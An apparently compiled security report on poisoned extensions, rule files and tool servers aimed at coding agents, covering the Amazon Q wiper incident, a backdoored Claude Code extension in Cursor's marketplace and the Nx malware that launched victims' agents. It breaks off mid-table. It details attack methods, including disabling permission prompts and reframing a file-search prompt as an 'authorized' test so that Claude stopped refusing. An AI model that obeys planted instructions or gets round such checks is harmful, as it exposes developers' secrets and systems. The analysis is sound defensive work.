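# Poisoned extensions, rule files and tool servers aimed at coding agents: the documented cases

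## How coding agents take instructions from extensions, rule files and tool servers

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine or in a build system (the servers that compile and test a company's code). Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Besides the user's request, an agent takes in text and software from the project folder, the code editor and outside services, and few users inspect all of it. Since 2025 attackers have put hostile text or malicious code into three of these inputs: extensions, which are add-ons for code editors; rule files, which hold standing instructions for the agent; and tool servers, which give the agent extra abilities.

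A coding agent combines a model with what Anthropic calls a harness, the code that opens files, runs shell commands, asks for permission and feeds each result back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts and checks the result, repeating these steps until the task is complete, sometimes through dozens of actions. The harness can enforce a rule because it is ordinary code, but the model may fail to follow one.

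### One session, step by step

Suppose a developer opens the code of an online shop and wants Claude Code to fix a failing test.

The editor starts first and loads its extensions. In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's editor, extensions run in a process with the same permissions as the editor. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, an extension can therefore read and write files, make network requests, start other programs and change project settings. Every extension gets these permissions, so even a colour theme has the same access as a debugger.

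The agent then starts in the project folder and looks for rule files. Claude Code's own format is CLAUDE.md, Cursor has .cursorrules, and several agents share AGENTS.md, which Claude Code can also read. A typical entry gives the command that runs the tests, or the preferred indentation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code joins the CLAUDE.md files from the working folder and every folder above it, and gives the combined text to the model at the start of each session. It loads files in subfolders when the model first works there. Anthropic describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model can break a rule that forbids something, and it may also ignore a hostile one.

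The same project folder may also hold settings files, which look similar to rule files but can carry shell commands that run without any decision by the model. VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and several package managers all accept such settings, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*. (SafeDep sells protection against malicious packages.) Some of these commands run when the developer installs packages or runs tests, others when the folder opens or an agent session begins, in most cases after a one-time trust prompt.

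The shop's project might also use a tool server, such as one that looks up orders in its database. These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, MCP is appealing because one shared interface replaces a separate integration for every tool, which is why Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code all follow the same client specification.

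The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out a fixed order for the exchange between agent and server. The agent requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs. When the model selects a tool, it generates a call, which the agent passes to the server. The server runs its code and returns a result for the model to read. The server's author therefore supplies text to the model through both the tool descriptions and every result. The list of tools can also change during a session. Claude Code now loads full tool descriptions only when the model needs them, but it loads tool names and the server's general instructions at the start.

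By this point, the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) contains the developer's request, the harness's instructions, the rule files, the text from the tool servers, and any source files and command outputs that have accumulated. The developer's request, such as "Fix the failing test", may be one line among thousands.

The agent can then run what Anthropic describes as "any command you could run", including build tools, scripts and package managers. If the fix needs a new package, the agent may fetch it from a package registry, a public store of reusable code such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Many packages include an install script, which runs automatically on installation. An agent's choice to install a date library, for example, can therefore run a stranger's code on the developer's machine.

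### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

Language models have no internal division between data and instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model predicts each from all the text before it. A harness can label a passage as coming from the user or from a web page, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make a model more likely to heed the labels but can't guarantee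 that it will. The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

Even with perfect labels, a coding agent would have to judge which documents to obey, and on which points, because much of the text in a project is supposed to instruct it. Rule files exist for that purpose, and a developer who asks an agent to follow the setup guide wants it to obey a document that somebody else wrote.

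In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This report mainly concerns planted instructions, a type of prompt injection in which the attacker puts text into a coding agent's toolchain for the agent to obey.

### Who can write to each channel, and what stands in the way

An extension's publisher controls its contents, as does anyone who takes over the publisher's account. Users get extensions from a marketplace, such as Microsoft's, Open VSX or Cursor's. Microsoft scans every new extension and update with several antivirus engines and runs it in a sealed test environment. If Microsoft later finds malware, it can forcibly remove the extension from users' editors. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) reports that the company reviewed 136 extensions for malicious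 code in the first months of 2025 and removed 110. An academic study, *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024), ran extensions in an instrumented copy of VS Code and found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of its sample. That figure covers behaviour that could leak data or damage the developer's environment, so it is not an estimate of how much of the marketplace is malware.

Updates weaken these checks. VS Code asks users whether they trust a publisher when they first install one of the publisher's extensions, but it then installs later versions in the background without asking again, as Cyber Security News' *VS Code Marketplace Flaw Let Attackers Include Malicious Extensions* points out. The marketplace scans updates too, but antivirus engines look for malicious code and may miss instructions to a model written in ordinary English.

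Anyone who can get a change into a project can alter its rule files. An outside contributor can send a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer may accept, and the maintainer's review is the main check. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports that rule files also spread through forums, public repositories and project templates. The person who copies a file from one of these sources may be its only reviewer. In 2025 Cursor told researchers that users were responsible for managing the risk, and GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing what Copilot suggests.

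Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md files, so instructions hidden in those comments don't reach the model. It also prompts the user before a project's rule file pulls in text from outside the working folder, and asks whether the user trusts a new folder. But Anthropic notes that the program saves the trust answer per folder, so a hostile rule added later would not trigger a new trust prompt.

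The package author controls a tool server, and the package often comes from a public registry. Anthropic reviews servers against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit their security. Claude Code asks for separate approval of servers that a project's configuration adds. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the agent to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking one. The protocol cannot enforce this requirement, as its designers acknowledge in the same document.

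The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the approval process is weak even where it exists, because a server that a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without further approval. *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, jokingly renames the standard the "Model Control Protocol", since a server that can inject prompts in effect controls the agent connected to it. A researcher told Infosecurity Magazine for *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* that removing a malicious package from npm leaves installed copies in place. Microsoft, by contrast, can remotely uninstall a VS Code extension.

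Web pages are the least restricted source, because anyone can publish one. For most page fetches, Claude Code uses a separate model call to read the page and passes only the answer to the main agent. This limits what a hostile page can pass to the main agent, but the separate call still has to read the hostile text.

The last check is the permission prompt, in which an agent asks its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Habit weakens this check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had one prompt in each session replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%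 after fifty or more prompts.

These numbers come from a vendor and support a product change. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so real developers may be more careful than 13.6% suggests. The 97% comes from ordinary use, but most of those commands were probably harmless, so approving them was reasonable. The fall over the course of a session is harder to attribute to these limitations.

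Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the standard starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, but Anthropic says the mode does not guarantee safety.

Approval checks, whether human or automated, cover only what the agent asks to do. An extension's code runs without going through the agent, so these checks do not cover it. A user who approves a call to a tool server can inspect the input, such as an order number, but not what the server's code does next.

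### Three kinds of attack

Reports of attacks on coding agents often put very different things under one heading. What separates them is the part the model plays.

In the type of attack most particular to coding agents, the payload (the part that does what the attacker wants) is text addressed to the model. For example, a contributor to a calendar app might use its rule file to tell agents, in plain English, to copy the project's passwords into every bug report they write. The instruction has no effect unless a model reads it and complies, and a better-trained model might refuse.

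Malicious code can also start an agent and give it a prompt. For example, an image-resizing package's install script could check whether the machine has a coding agent, launch it and prompt it to search the disk for bank documents. The attacker's code already runs with the user's permissions, but using the agent means the attacker doesn't have to write a search program. The script prompts the agent in the user's place, so there is no user request to override and this is not strictly prompt injection. The model may still refuse, but the machine is already compromised by then.

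Lastly, an agent's tool may simply be ordinary malware. For example, a tool server could convert currencies correctly while sending the developer's access tokens (secret strings that let their holder act as a given account) to a stranger. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent this theft, because the model has a legitimate reason to call the tool. The malicious code doesn't depend on an agent either, and would steal the same tokens if it were hidden in a screensaver.

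Some attacks combine code with text addressed to the model, and each part needs its own label. If the currency server's description also contained an instruction to open private files, that instruction would be text addressed to the model, whatever the server's code did. A shell command in a settings file is code, even when the file is stored alongside CLAUDE.md.

### Four grades of evidence

How much anyone knows about an attack is a separate matter from its kind. The line in the calendar app's rule file could stand at any of four grades:

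- **Proof of concept.** Researchers add the line to their own copy of the app, run an agent on it and watch a dummy password leak. The attack can work, and it has no victims.
- **Planted in the wild.** Someone outside a research test gets the line into the public project, where real users could meet it. Whether any agent obeyed is unknown.
- **Run on a victim's machine.** The agent of a developer who never agreed to a test reads the line and acts on it. For malicious code, the equivalent is that the program executes.
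- **Harm confirmed.** The passwords turn up in a public bug report, or the project's owners find that a stranger has used them.

A download count alone qualifies only for the second grade, because build systems and security scanners download packages too, and a model must still follow the planted instruction after the download. Better evidence often exists, since Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result as plain text on the user's disk. But victims hold these records and may never look at them. Much of the public evidence comes instead from security firms that sell protection. They can take a malicious package apart and describe its payload exactly without seeing the machines where it ran.

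## Tampered extensions: Amazon Q Developer in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

In two documented cases, an attacker got hostile code into the extension of a widely used coding agent, and users could then receive it as a routine update. The code added to the Amazon Q Developer extension in July 2025 tried to start an agent and prompt it to destroy the user's data. Anthropic's Claude Code extension was the target in October 2026, and the code added to it was an ordinary backdoor that did not involve a language model.

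### How the intruder got into Amazon's code

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS develops the agent's VS Code extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. AWS CodeBuild turns the source code into finished software. It can also build each pull request automatically, so maintainers can see whether the change works before spending time on it.

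Automatic builds are risky because building a program usually means running scripts from its own folder. If a stranger submits the pull request, their scripts run on the company's build machine. That machine holds an access token for the repository, which CodeBuild needs to fetch the code. *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS, 2025) explains that code in a pull request could copy the build machine's memory and extract the token from it.

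What a thief can do next depends on what the token allows. The Amazon Q repository was already public, so a read-only token would have been worth little. This one also let its holder change the code. The bulletin on the incident itself (AWS-2025-015), AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), describes the token as "inappropriately scoped". With it, the intruder could commit changes to the project directly, and no maintainer had to accept a pull request first. (A separate flaw, the subject of the OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026), lay in how the extension loaded a project's configuration files.)

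Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering worked with AWS on the CodeBuild weakness. While investigating it, AWS found that someone had already exploited it to take tokens for two repositories, one for Amazon Q's extension and one for a software kit for Microsoft's .NET platform. An AWS spokesperson said users of the .NET kit did not need to take any action, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025).

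The intruder described the break-in differently. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, the intruder claimed to have simply submitted a pull request, after which AWS handed over "admin credentials on a silver platter". SC Media dates the pull request to 13 July, while Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* puts it in late June. Michael Bargury, who wrote the Zenity timeline, co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. He searched GH Archive, a log of public GitHub activity, and found no June activity in the repository from the intruder's known account.

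AWS and the intruder may still be describing the same event, since a pull request that triggers a build and exposes the repository's token could fairly be called credentials on a platter. Bargury searched for only one account name, so he would have missed a pull request from another account. But the pull request has not surfaced. Bargury told The Stack that the commit that extracted the token was still missing, and the same article reported that AWS appeared to be deleting the attacker's activity from GitHub.

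According to AWS's later account, the intruder used a pull request to steal the token, then used the token to commit the malicious code. Some early coverage also got this wrong. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* says the intruder put the destructive prompt in pull requests.

AWS's first repair of CodeBuild was incomplete. In August 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, looked at four other AWS repositories that used filters to limit automatic builds to approved contributors. Wiz's *CodeBreach* explains that the filters accepted any GitHub account whose ID number contained an approved ID number. Wiz registered such an account, opened a pull request and took the token for AWS's JavaScript SDK from a process that the new memory protection did not cover. AWS corrected the filters within two days of the report and said it found no evidence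 in its logs that anyone else had used the flaw.

### From commit to release

GitHub's public records give the order of events to the second. These are the main ones from the Zenity Labs timeline, in UTC:

- 13 July, 07:52: the intruder's account posts a complaint on the project's page that Amazon Q is deceptive.
- 13 July, 19:26: a second account adds a file to the project's scripts folder, named as a backup of one of the extension's source files. Bargury found nothing harmful in it.
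- 13 July, 20:10: the intruder's account edits the backup so that it starts Amazon Q's command-line agent with a destructive prompt.
- 13 July, 20:30: the same account edits the packaging script, which assembles the extension for release.
- 17 July, 20:29: AWS releases version 1.84.0.
- 18 July, 23:21: a pull request with three reviewers removes the edit to the packaging script.
- 19 July, 03:58: AWS releases version 1.85.0.
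- 23 July, 14:02: 404 Media publishes its story.

The edited packaging script downloaded the altered backup file and replaced the real source file with it just before packaging. It did this only for production builds, which go to customers, so test builds contained clean code and behaved normally.

This arrangement also hid the prompt from anyone reading the main version of the code. A careful reviewer could have noticed that the packaging script now downloaded something, but would have had to follow the download to find out what. The intruder gave the commit the same message as a genuine change by the second account, so it looked like routine work in a list of recent changes. 13 July was a Sunday. Bargury told The Stack that these choices were the work of a sophisticated attacker, even though the prompt looked clumsy.

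Parts of the sequence remain unexplained. The script found the backup file through a tag, a label that points to one version of the code. AWS's automation account had created a tag of that name about half an hour before the destructive prompt was in the file, so someone must have moved or replaced the tag later. Bargury could not establish who triggered the automation, or whether the second account belonged to an accomplice or to an innocent developer whose work the intruder used as cover.

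### What the prompt asked for, and why it failed

The intruder wrote the prompt in plain English and presented the job as cleaning. The agent was to return the computer to a near-factory state, keep working until it had finished, and log its deletions on the same machine. CyberInsider lists the targets as the user's home directory and the servers, stored files and user identities in the user's AWS account. Developers often hold credentials for systems they share with colleagues, so a successful run could have destroyed shared data as well as the contents of one laptop.

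The extension's own code launched Amazon Q and switched off the agent's permission prompts. The attack is therefore better described as malicious code that starts an agent than as prompt injection, the term used in press reports. A tampered extension for Trivy, a security scanner, used a similar design in 2026.

AWS changed its explanation of the failure as it investigated. In its first public statement, which SC Media quoted, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved code modification and that the code was incorrectly formatted. In the version of 25 July, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code went out with the extension, but said a syntax error kept it from running and so from changing any service or customer environment.

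One misplaced character can stop a program, so a syntax error suggests that the command failed before the agent began work and that no model received the prompt. If so, the incident does not show whether Amazon Q would have obeyed it. AWSInsider took the formatting flaw to mean that Amazon Q could not interpret the prompt, which is unlikely because language models cope easily with badly formatted English.

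Sources also disagree over whether anything ran. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, mentions reports that the code executed without causing harm. The Stack reported that the faulty prompt "could be seen executing on customer endpoints", meaning users' machines. Wiz wrote in January 2026 that the payload had executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Most likely the extension's code ran and issued its command, which then failed. If so, the case meets the third grade of evidence, code that ran on a victim's machine, but harm is not confirmed.

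AWS concluded from the code that no customer had lost anything, because it had found an error that would have stopped the command from running. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist quoted by The Stack, argued that AWS could not know this. The log of deletions would have been on each customer's own disk, where AWS could not read it. That objection would be decisive if AWS had claimed to have checked customers' machines, but its conclusion depends on whether it diagnosed the error correctly. Wiz also reported that the payload failed.

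The intruder claimed to have broken the wiper on purpose, as a warning, and The Stack considers this likely. The packaging script was written with care, so a careless mistake in the last step seems odd. But an attacker whose wiper had failed by accident would have good reason to say the same.

### Four days of silence

The published accounts also differ on when AWS found out. According to Toulas, security researchers reported the problem on 23 July and AWS released the clean version the next day. That release date is wrong, because GitHub's records show that version 1.85.0 was already out on 19 July. AWS said it revoked the credentials and removed the code after learning of the problem, so it must have known by the evening of 18 July UTC, when the corrective pull request appeared.

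AWS's bulletin gives its publication time as 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* likewise reported no public advisory before that Wednesday evening, though AWSInsider dates the bulletin to 19 July. AWS had thus shipped the fix more than four days before it told customers why they needed it, and it told them only after 404 Media had published its story. A former AWS manager told The Information that this silence was arguably a bigger misstep than the malicious code.

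Most users probably moved to 1.85.0 during those days without noticing, because VS Code updates extensions in the background. Users who had turned off automatic updates had no reason to update quickly. AWS eventually withdrew 1.84.0 and advised customers to remove every remaining copy, including any in modified versions of the extension.

### Why 950,000 installs is not a count of people exposed

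Most reports of the incident cited a large number of installations or users. CyberInsider gave more than 950,000 installations and SC Media more than 964,000. The OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated summary, instead described "nearly a million users" as exposed to potential harm.

The figure is the total number of installs since AWS first listed the extension, taken from its marketplace page. It includes people who tried the extension once and removed it, and it can count a developer with three computers three times. It does not show who received version 1.84.0.

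A user received that version only by installing the extension, or having an open editor update it, while 1.84.0 was the current release. This period lasted about 31 and a half hours, going by the GitHub release times. CyberInsider's "at least 48 hours" and Quinn's "roughly two days" are both longer, though the marketplace may have switched versions somewhat later than GitHub. The payload also called Amazon Q's command-line agent, a separate program, so it would have had nothing to start on a computer without that agent.

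The true number could still be large, since background updates can reach many users within a day. CyberInsider reported thousands of downloads but named no source. AWS is the obvious source for a better figure, but its bulletins don't give one.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Bargury warned in 2025 that the Amazon intruder could have pushed a backdoor to every developer who used the affected tools. Fifteen months later, someone put a backdoor into a coding agent's extension by a different route.

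Cursor's editor has its own extension marketplace, which serves extensions from a cache of copies taken from Open VSX. On 29 October 2026 an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into that cache. According to the first version of Cursor's *Security notice*, the altered copies were online from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the attacker had added 66 lines to the top of the extension's main file and changed nothing else, so Claude Code kept working as usual. The added lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never opened a conversation with Claude or clicked anything.

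Their purpose was to give the attacker a way to log in. SSH is a standard method of controlling a computer remotely, and each computer keeps a list of the keys it accepts. The malicious code added the attacker's key to this list and tried to switch on the computer's SSH service. It then opened a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to get back into the computer. Attackers favour this arrangement, known as a reverse tunnel, because firewalls usually block incoming connections from strangers but allow outgoing ones. A background task retried the connection about once a minute and could keep running after the extension was removed.

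The code also sent the attacker a description of the computer, including the user's name, Git email address and public internet address. According to OpenSourceMalware, the description listed up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) whose names suggested passwords or cloud keys. It included only the names, but a name can reveal which cloud provider a company uses.

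The payload was ordinary malware that arrived inside a coding agent's extension. It contained no text for a model to read and did not try to start an agent. The attacker needed only a popular extension that developers trusted, so an altered colour theme with as many users would have worked just as well.

### The errors in the backdoor

The backdoor could work only if the victim's computer accepted SSH connections. Most personal computers don't by default, and turning the service on requires administrator rights, which an extension normally lacks. In *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, an analysis for the Mac security firm Phorion, Hall (2026) also found mistakes in the code. On a Mac, the code checked whether remote login was off by searching the system's response for the word "off". Without administrator rights, macOS returns an error message instead, so the code didn't find the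 word and continued as though remote login were already on. On Windows, it tried to run its setup command through a program that a standard Windows computer does not have.

As a result, the attacker could not log in through the tunnel on most machines. Cursor wrote that the attempt to turn on SSH would fail except in "highly unusual circumstances" where the user had started the editor with administrator rights. Hall points out that the attacker's key would also work immediately on a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login, or as soon as the owner did so later. Cursor's reassurance covers only the attempt to turn on SSH, so it does not apply to people who were already using it.

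The other steps did not depend on SSH, and according to Cursor, the code still added the key, installed the background task and sent the description of the computer. Cursor persuaded the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, which cut off the tunnel and the reports. It also advised anyone with an affected machine to replace all credentials the machine could reach. Cursor did not report in either version of the notice that the attacker logged in to anyone's computer.

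### Which versions, and which marketplaces

Cursor's first notice listed one version of the extension, 2.1.313. A revision of 30 October, which survives in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ* ("Security notice"), lists both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, for Windows and macOS. Cursor also changed its lists of file fingerprints, the strings that security teams use to recognise known malicious files. It moved the Windows fingerprint first listed under 2.1.313 to 2.1.312, and added new fingerprints for 2.1.313 on both systems. A team that searched only for the original fingerprints could have missed infected machines. Hall also found instructions for Linux in the payload, but Cursor lists no altered Linux build.

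Cursor's first notice gave a figure of 5,000 users, but the revised notice omits it. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) therefore credited the figure to the news site BleepingComputer and noted that Cursor gave none. The figure returned in Cursor's longer account of 13 November, which said that at most 5,000 users had requested the relevant cached versions on the day in question and had "potentially" received the malicious build. This is much better evidence than the Amazon install count because it covers particular versions on a particular day. However, it is an upper limit, and it comes from the company whose marketplace failed.

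Early reports differed more sharply on where the malware had been. OpenSourceMalware reported that its sample came from Open VSX, and suggested that someone might have compromised the account of the Anthropic employee who publishes the extension there. If the sample did come from Open VSX, users of every editor that gets extensions from it would have been at risk. But OpenSourceMalware also wrote in the same article that the origin of the files it analysed "is not established". Hall wrote that the npm and VS Code copies of 2.1.313 had also disappeared from their registries, and credited Cursor with pulling them, although Cursor runs neither registry. Those copies may have been withdrawn as a precaution, so their removal is not in itself evidence that they were infected.

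Later statements indicate that only Cursor's marketplace carried the malicious version. Cursor wrote on 13 November that Open VSX never had the malware. Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, examined registry records and also placed the malicious version in Cursor's marketplace (*Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace*, 2026). An Anthropic staff member wrote on X that the copies on the company's official channels were safe and that only Cursor users had a problem, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor is best placed to know what happened on its own systems, and its statements also explain how an altered copy could appear under Anthropic's name without anyone accessing Anthropic's account.

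### From a supplier's leaked key to the marketplace

Cursor's 13 November account, *An update on our recent security incident*, traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that provides infrastructure for training and running AI models. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a data store. The key leaked from Fireworks, and the attacker used it to copy the data.

The store held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was permitted to use for training models. They came from users who had not switched on the product's privacy mode. Such records contain whatever an agent read or printed, including some secrets. Cursor had removed most of the credentials but missed a few, and the attacker used those to get into several online services that Cursor's staff used. From there the attacker reached archived source code, customer support data and more credentials. One stolen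 credential gave access to the marketplace cache.

Cursor says the exposed sessions belonged to fewer than 0.05% of users outside privacy mode, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed. Even one working credential can be enough to continue an attack. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

Fireworks reported that it was breached twice in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes that the company discovered the first breach on 6 October and that its investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. In the second, attackers went through an outside cloud provider and reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October. Cursor does not specify which breach exposed its key, so the attribution to a criminal group does not establish who planted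 the extension. A different attacker may have carried out the second breach or obtained the key afterwards.

### The same channel with different defences

Both attackers exploited the trust users already had in an extension, but they tampered with the extensions at different stages. Comparing Cursor's copy of the Claude Code extension with the one on Open VSX would have exposed the change immediately. That kind of comparison would not have caught the Amazon Q attack, because AWS itself had built and published the malicious version.

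Marketplace scanning has similar gaps. The Claude Code attacker wrote directly to the cache, so a check at publication would not have caught the tampering. The Amazon payload went through the normal publishing process, but its destructive part was English text, which antivirus engines may miss.

Permission prompts would not have stopped either payload, because the Amazon Q payload turned them off and the Claude Code backdoor never went through the agent. A well-trained model could have helped only in the Amazon Q case, by refusing to wipe the disk.

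In both cases, a mistake in the attacker's code, deliberate or not, limited the damage more than any defence did. The mistake gave more protection in the Amazon case, where the attack depended on one command and did nothing after it failed. The Claude Code attack had several independent steps, so it left a hostile key and a background task on the victim's computer even though it failed to switch on SSH.

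Matt Moore of Chainguard, a company that sells secured software components, told The Stack that in the Amazon case "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." He was right about the break-in, because the same weakness in the build system would have exposed any other project. His remark fits the Cursor attack less well because, although the backdoor was conventional, the attacker found the first useful credentials in saved records of coding agents at work.

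## Malware that starts the victim's own coding agent

The Amazon Q wiper apparently failed before any agent received its prompt. About five weeks later, on 26 August 2025, an attacker published malware to npm that looked for coding agents on each machine it reached and started them with a prompt requesting a list of files. On some machines, the agents produced the list.

Malware that can start an agent can already read the user's files, so the attacker must expect some other benefit from using one.

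### Why hand the search to an agent

A conventional credential stealer carries its own search program, with a list of folders and file names to look for. Antivirus engines can be updated to recognise that code. Malware that starts an agent can replace the search program with a paragraph of English, from which the model writes the search commands at run time. The commands differ from one run to the next, which gives a scanner less to match. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* adds that analysts who run the malware on a sealed test machine won't see this step work unless that machine also has an agent.

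The search also looks like normal use, because agents routinely look through folders and read configuration files, and security software may trust them to do so. In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), Paul McCarty, head of research at Safety, which sells protection against malicious packages, calls this an evolution of "living off the land". In such attacks, the attacker uses trusted programs already on the victim's machine instead of bringing their own. McCarty adds that the model's general knowledge lets it guess where credentials are likely to be on a particular machine.

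Malware that starts the victim's own coding agent also uses the victim's access to a model. LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025, instead sent its prompts to a model on the hosting site Hugging Face. Malware of that sort usually has to carry an access key, which can help investigators detect it. A coding agent on a developer's machine is usually logged in already, so malware that starts it doesn't need to carry a key.

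The attacker pays for all this in reliability. The agent may be missing, logged out or out of credit, and the model may refuse.

### How the attacker got into Nx

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the post-mortem from Nx's makers. In the Nx break-in, as in the one at AWS, a stranger's pull request triggered an automated job that had too many permissions.

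The Nx maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* (2025) reproduces, gives the sequence. On 21 August the team added an automatic check of pull request titles. The check pasted each title into a shell command, so anyone could put a command of their own in a title and the project's build system would run it. The job also held a token with write access to the repository. A post on X pointed out the flaw that same evening, and the team removed the check the next day. But older branches of the project still contained it, and on 24 August the attacker apparently aimed a pull request at one of them. The attacker then used the job's token to start the project's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent out the token for publishing to npm. (Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code had generated the flawed check.)

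The first malicious versions appeared on npm at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Over about the next two hours, the attacker published 19 versions of eight packages.

Accounts of how long the malicious Nx packages stayed online range from four hours to more than five. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the build-security company StepSecurity, gives 5 hours and 20 minutes. That figure runs until the Nx organisation's owner revoked the compromised account's access. In Kurmi's timeline, npm had already removed the malicious versions of the main package after 4 hours and 12 minutes. Two lesser packages stayed up for almost twelve hours.

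Some victims had no project that used Nx, but they had Nx Console, a genuine extension for VS Code. When the editor started, the extension fetched the latest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor during those four hours was enough to run the malware.

### What the script did itself, and what it left to the agent

The malware was an install script that quit at once on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it used ordinary code to copy the machine's environment variables, get the user's GitHub token from GitHub's command-line tool, and read the npm settings file, where npm keeps its token.

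The script then looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any that it found, with permission requests turned off, and gave each one a prompt. The earliest version of the prompt told the agent to search the user's folders for files whose names suggested cryptocurrency wallets, private keys or stored passwords, and to list their locations in a text file, one per line.

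The script's ordinary code then read every file on the list and uploaded the contents, along with the tokens, to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also added a line to the victim's shell settings that tried to shut the computer down whenever a terminal opened.

The agent only supplied a list of file locations. But the script did not search for wallets or SSH keys itself, so it could steal them only where an agent had listed them. Kurmi names both among the things the malware stole.

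### How often the agent produced anything

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* uses data from more than 1,000 of the about 1,700 users whose secrets the malware published. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents. Claude Code was the most common, while roughly 15% had Gemini CLI and 5% had Amazon Q.

The malware often failed even when the victim had a coding agent installed. Some agents had run out of credit or had faulty credentials, and some installations of Claude Code still required the user's approval before they would run without permission prompts. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because it was restricted to the working folder by default. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless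 files.

Wiz concludes that the agent step got data out in under a quarter of cases. The more than 20,000 stolen files, from 225 users, contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, mostly keys to AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first prompt had been written to find it.

GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found fewer agents, with one on 33% of compromised systems. The malware tried to use an agent on 366 systems, and the agent wrote the list of files on 95 of them (26%). That percentage may not be comparable with Wiz's "under a quarter". Wiz found leaked files in 250 cases out of a thousand or so, which suggests that it was counting all victims. GitGuardian's 95 systems are only about 9% of all the compromised systems it examined, so on either count most victims lost nothing through the agent.

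### Four prompts in two hours

The attacker rewrote the prompt during the attack. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, analysed 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found four different prompts. Wiz found three, and assigns some of them to different versions than McCarty does. McCarty then ran each prompt several times on a test Mac with permission prompts turned off.

| What the prompt asked for | First seen (UTC) | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
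|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets and keys, by name | 26 August, 22:31 | Worked every time; 37,810 files | Refused every time |
| Text files, for an "authorized" security test | 26 August, 23:54 | Worked half the time; about 408,000 files in one run | Worked every time; 181,071 files |
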